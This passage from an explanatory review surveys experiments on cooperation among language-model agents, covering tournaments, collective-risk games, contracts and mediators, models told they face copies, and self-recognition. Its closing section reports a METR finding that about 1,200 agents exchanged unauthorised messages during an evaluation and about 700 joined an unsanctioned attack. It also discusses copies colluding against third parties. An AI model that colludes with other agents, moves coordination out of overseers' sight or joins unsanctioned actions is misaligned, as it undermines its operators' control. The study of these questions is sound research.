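| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 30% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 9% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 63% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1% | 3% | 100% |

The cooperative and aggressive strategies cooperated with each other at almost exactly the same rate, as would be expected from reciprocity.

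Zúñiga Bolívar then ran a Moran process in populations of 12 agents whose strategies all came from one model. When the three attitudes started with equal numbers and there was no noise, the aggressive strategies took over in 2 to 27 percent of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. The advantage of cooperation largely disappeared when aggressive agents started with eight of the 12 places and noise flipped 10 percent of moves. They then took over in 52 to 77 percent of runs, compared with 67 percent expected by chance.

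Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest figure, 77 percent. Zúñiga Bolívar found that the company behind a model predicted the outcome better than the model's generation did. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had used a different evolutionary tournament and also found Google's models more aggressive and OpenAI's more cooperative.

### Six players and a shared risk

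A group of copies can look cooperative even if no member is responding to the others. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units and puts 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends up with less than 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining savings with probability p.

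If each player pays a fair share of 20 units, everyone keeps the other 20. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average. The group therefore does best to meet the target when p is above one half and to pay nothing when it is below.

The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, starting with groups of six copies of the same model. Four of the five models paid roughly the fair share at every positive level of risk. Four also paid when the risk was zero, even though paying could then only reduce their own payoff. In separate questions, several models correctly identified which option was worth more at a given risk, but their payments hardly changed.

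The prompt partly explains this. It described the pool as a climate account, stated that the group must reach the target, and suggested an equal split. Neutral wording alone did not reduce payments at zero risk, but most models paid less there when the prompt also stated that only their own final payoff mattered. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk to paying the fair share at high risk.

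Six copies of a model will meet the target whether they always pay 2 units a round or watch the others and adjust. To tell these strategies apart, Huynh and colleagues had each model play with scripted partners. When the partners' payments meant that any contribution would be a loss for the model, no model responded by paying nothing, and two models kept paying after their payments could no longer affect the outcome.

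In groups that mixed two models, a single member that stopped paying in the last round could make a group fail when it would otherwise have succeeded. Suppose five members have paid 20 units each and the sixth has paid 18, so the pool holds 118. At a risk of 0.9, the five can expect to keep 2 units each and the sixth 2.2. If the sixth had paid 2 more units, everyone would have kept 20.

The member that paid less still finished ahead of the others, as always happens within one group. In the researchers' simulations, selection favoured the model that paid least when the population was a single group of six. In a population of 30 with randomly formed groups, selection favoured a model that paid exactly the fair share, provided the risk was moderate or high. Murase and Baek found a similar conflict between outscoring one's own group and belonging to a group that does well.

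### Which arrangements work beyond a pair

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared ways of making cooperation pay for agents that care only about their own scores. They instructed every model to maximise its own points and used four games:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from 2 to 5 dollars. Both receive the lower price, and the player who named it also takes 2 dollars from the other.
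- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the return.
- In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to pay into a common fund.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. When they played each game only once, all except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but only about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

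The researchers then added one of four arrangements. With repetition, the same players continued to another round with probability 0.8 and could see the last three rounds. With reputation, players changed partners every round but could see their new partners' recent records. A fuller version of reputation also showed the records of those partners' earlier partners.

With mediation, players could let a mediator choose their move, following a public plan that depended on which players had delegated. With contracts, players could agree to pay one another depending on their moves. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves, and each group used the proposal with the most approval votes.

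The scores below are averages across all four games, on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average score after a simulated population had shifted towards the models that earned the most.

| Arrangement | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partners' records only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
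| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of players only three times, so the averages are more reliable than any single result. They prove that all these arrangements can support full cooperation among rational players, so the differences come from how the models played. Constant defection is also an equilibrium.

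The three-player public goods game tests whether an arrangement works for more than two players. A player who contributes 1 point gets back half a point and gives each of the other two half a point, so contributing loses half a point whatever the others do. If a contract requires anyone who doesn't contribute to give half a point to each of the others, withholding the point saves half a point but loses a whole one. Each player then does better by contributing, without having to recognise the others or predict their moves. In this game, 94 percent of the models' contract proposals made contributing at least as good as not contributing, whatever the others did.

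Mediators were harder to design for three players. In the public goods game, if the mediator contributes for the players only when all three have delegated, each gets 1.5 points, compared with 1 point if nobody contributes. But if it also contributes when only two have delegated, the third can stay out and get 2 points. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 percent of the proposed mediators made delegation an equilibrium. The rate was about 22 percent lower in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma.

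Under Repetition, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the same two games. First-round defection was even more common under Reputation, where every model except the two Gemini versions defected at least half the time in these games.

Later in the reputation games, models defected at least 80 percent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Fuller records, which let a player check whether a partner's defection had been a punishment, reduced cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long histories poorly.

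A mediator works partly like a recognition signal, because it can limit its cooperation to players that have delegated to it. But any player can delegate, so the group isn't closed to outsiders. Contracts didn't exclude anyone either, since they applied to every player in the game. The researchers warn that agents could also cooperate at the expense of others. The obvious case would be a contract between two players against a third, which their experiments did not test.

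### Telling a model that it faces itself

No model in these experiments was told that its partner was a copy. Long and Teplica (2025) told models this in *The AI in the Mirror*, using a 20-round public goods game. Each player received 10 points a round and chose how many to put into a pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. With two players, each point contributed returns 0.8 to each of them, so the contributor loses 0.2 of a point. Yet both get 16 points a round if they contribute everything and only 10 if they contribute nothing.

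A selfish player might still have a reason to pay if its partner is a copy. Suppose the player must pay everything or nothing, and expects a copy to make the same choice with probability s. Paying everything is then worth 16s + 8(1 − s), and paying nothing is worth 10s + 18(1 − s). Paying everything is better if s is above 0.625.

This argument treats the player's own choice as evidence of what the copy will do. Causal decision theorists reject it, because choosing to pay doesn't cause the copy to pay, and paying nothing earns 2 points more whatever the copy does. If models followed the argument, selfish ones should pay more when they learn they face a copy. Models that already aimed at the common good would have no reason to pay less.

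In their first study, Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3 235B. The researchers told each model in its prompt either that it was playing another AI agent or, falsely, that it was playing itself. They also told it to prioritise collective welfare, told it to prioritise its own payoff, or gave it no aim. They ran 100 games for each of the nine combinations of aims.

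The second study reworded the prompts, which no longer asked for reasoning or repeated the rules and the partner's name in every round. The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed on average when it was told it was playing itself.

| Model | Both collective, study 1 | Both neutral, study 1 | Both selfish, study 1 | Both collective, study 2 | Both neutral, study 2 | Both selfish, study 2 |
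|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | +0.1 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

The argument about copies fits how the selfish models behaved in the first study, but the collective models did the opposite of what it predicts. Most of the effect vanished in the second study, where the average size of the change across all nine combinations and four models fell from 1.8 points to 0.4. Long and Teplica call the differences in the second study slightly less pronounced, which understates the drop. In each study, the differences were statistically significant for only five or six of the nine combinations.

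The reminders may have caused some of the first result. In its written reasoning, Claude sometimes treated the repeated rules as a hint to reconsider its strategy. In one game it counted seven reminders and took them as a growing emphasis on competition. Such remarks appeared in only a few dozen rounds, but the reminders could have influenced play in others too. They can't explain all of it, because in the first study GPT-4o, Claude and Qwen3 already showed gaps of 2 to 3 points in the opening round.

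Only the third study used real copies. Four instances of one model, all with the same aim, played 50 games under each description of their partners. Given a collective aim, copies of Claude contributed up to almost 2.5 points more when told in the prompt that they were playing themselves, and copies of Llama contributed up to 1.5 points more. Copies of Qwen3 contributed more for the first five rounds. In the earlier studies, models with a collective aim had usually contributed less because of the same information.

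Other results were not significant or were in the opposite direction. GPT-4o showed no significant difference with any aim, nor did Claude with a selfish aim, or Llama and Qwen3 with a neutral one. With a selfish aim, Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 points more, while Llama contributed less and stopped earlier. Long and Teplica count seven of the 12 comparisons as significant.

Information about a partner's identity can change what a model does, but the direction of the change depends on the model, the aim and the wording. No model was told that it was playing a different named model, so the studies can't separate the effect of facing oneself from the effect of seeing any model's name. All four models are more than a year old.

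A name is also a crude measure of similarity. *Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) analyses games in which each player sees a single number indicating how similar the two players' rules are. Both players can then use a rule that cooperates only when their rules are similar enough. If one player switched to constant defection, the rules would become less similar and the other player would defect too. This gives each player an ordinary causal reason to keep the cooperative rule.

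The idea resembles CliqueBot with some tolerance for differences. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that the single number can support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to the other player's code. They also used simple machine-learning methods to train agents to cooperate this way. The language models in the public goods game had no such measure, only a claim about identity that was false in two of the three studies.

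### Recognising a copy

A tournament program identifies a team-mate by its opening moves, whereas a language-model agent might learn from its prompt that it faces a copy, or might have to work this out. In Long and Teplica's first two studies, falsely telling models that they faced a copy changed how much they contributed, so a prompt can act as a signal even when no copy is present. Anyone who could insert such a claim could presumably exploit a model that trusted it, much as a mimic exploits a trusting signaller. This is an inference, because the researchers made the false claims and no player used one to gain an advantage.

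Working out an opponent's strategy from its moves can be difficult. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026), a small reasoning model played 250 games of 30 rounds each against five fixed programs. The prompt showed the ten most recent rounds. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers tested which program the model identified as its opponent.

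The model misidentified tit for tat in almost half of the rounds it played against it. In 94.6 percent of those cases, it had identified tit for tat earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned the idea. This happened partly because, after ten rounds of mutual defection, tit for tat looks just like a program that always defects. The model increasingly confused the two and then defected more, although cooperation would have scored higher.

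Identifying a copy is harder than identifying a strategy, because different models can follow the same strategy. In the ten-round matches that Pal and colleagues ran, every model cooperated with every other, at least until the last round, so their moves could not have revealed which partners were copies.

Text might reveal more about an agent's identity than its moves do. Long and Teplica review earlier work on self-recognition, which has produced conflicting results. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models could distinguish their own text from text by people and other models. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson and colleagues, 2024) asked models to pick their own answers to questions out of a set and found no consistent ability to do so.

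An agent may also assume that others resemble it. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found this in the reasoning of Gemini agents that didn't know one another's payoffs. Each agent estimated what the others would gain by assuming that their payoffs were like its own. In one game, two agents bid for shares of a resource and learned to keep their bids low. Each gained 0.5 if both bid 0.5, and 0.9 if both bid 0.1.

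The prompt encouraged this coordination with an explanation of why low bids would help both agents, a suggestion to use a low bid as a signal, and instructions to match low bids and punish high ones. A low bid was an offer to anyone, unlike a team's signal, which is supposed to exclude outsiders. In larger groups, the agents came close to the best joint outcome only when they could see each other's individual bids, not just the total.

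### Whether copies share an aim

All the programs in a tournament team serve one author's plan. But copies of a language model can have opposing aims if they are given different prompts, even though their weights, the numbers set by training, are identical. In Zúñiga Bolívar's matches, GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies always cooperated with one another, while its aggressive ones cooperated with them only 3 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies replaced the model's other strategies in up to 77 percent of runs.

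Those strategies had no information about who had written their opponents, so the results don't rule out favouritism between copies that know of each other. They do show that a common origin is not enough to produce cooperation. The 76-point difference measured by Ye and colleagues suggests that even copies with the same stated aim might behave very differently if their prompts were laid out differently. However, they compared separate runs and did not test copies with different layouts against each other.

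Copies with identical prompts are more likely to act alike, but that doesn't mean they are working together. Selfish Llama 4 copies contributed less when told in the prompt that they were playing themselves, so knowing this brought them no closer to the best joint result. The fair-share players studied by Huynh and colleagues often succeeded as a group because the amounts they each habitually contributed happened to add up to the target.

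### Whether copies accept unequal roles

A helper must keep cooperating with a leader that defects against it. With the neutral prompt, none of the five models that Pal and colleagues tested would have made a reliable helper. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o always defected after an opponent had exploited them, and Llama did so in 37 of 50 trials. GPT-5's strategy fell between two known strategies that both retaliate.

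Some models in the collective-risk game kept contributing at a loss, but to a common pool rather than to one chosen partner. Cosa Nostra's Hitmen were selective because outsiders can exploit unconditional cooperation. The small model that Das and Dube studied, for example, learned to defect once it had identified an opponent that always cooperated.

Contracts produced unequal payoffs even without a team. On a scale where full cooperation gives everyone 1, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45. But two selfish players would have no reason to agree to be leader and helper, even if they could pay each other, because together they would earn less than two cooperators.

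Someone who controlled both agents and cared about only one of them would have a reason to make the other accept exploitation, as the tournament programmers did. A single sentence made all five models exploit their opponents, so a prompt could probably also make a model accept exploitation. This is an inference, because no experiment described here assigned the roles of exploiter and exploited to copies, or set one group of agents against another.

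### Coordination by open messages

In most of these experiments, agents could communicate only through their moves, but agents in real use can often exchange messages. In its August 2026 report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, the AI evaluation organisation METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged messages without authorisation during an evaluation in July, and that about 700 of them had joined one unsanctioned attack.

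Programs could use prearranged signals, such as Southampton's code words, to identify a leader or a helper, but not to suggest a new plan. Language-model agents can do that with open messages, and can also divide up work and persuade agents they had no previous agreement with. Sending messages doesn't use up moves in a game, so agents can recruit others without first sacrificing points.

However, a message doesn't prove who sent it or that the sender will keep a promise. About 500 of the agents in the July incident did not join the attack, so exchanging messages did not commit an agent to taking part. Open messages are also easier to investigate than signals hidden in ordinary moves. Slany and Kienreich could not tell from a match record why a program had helped its opponent, whereas an agent may state its purpose in a message.
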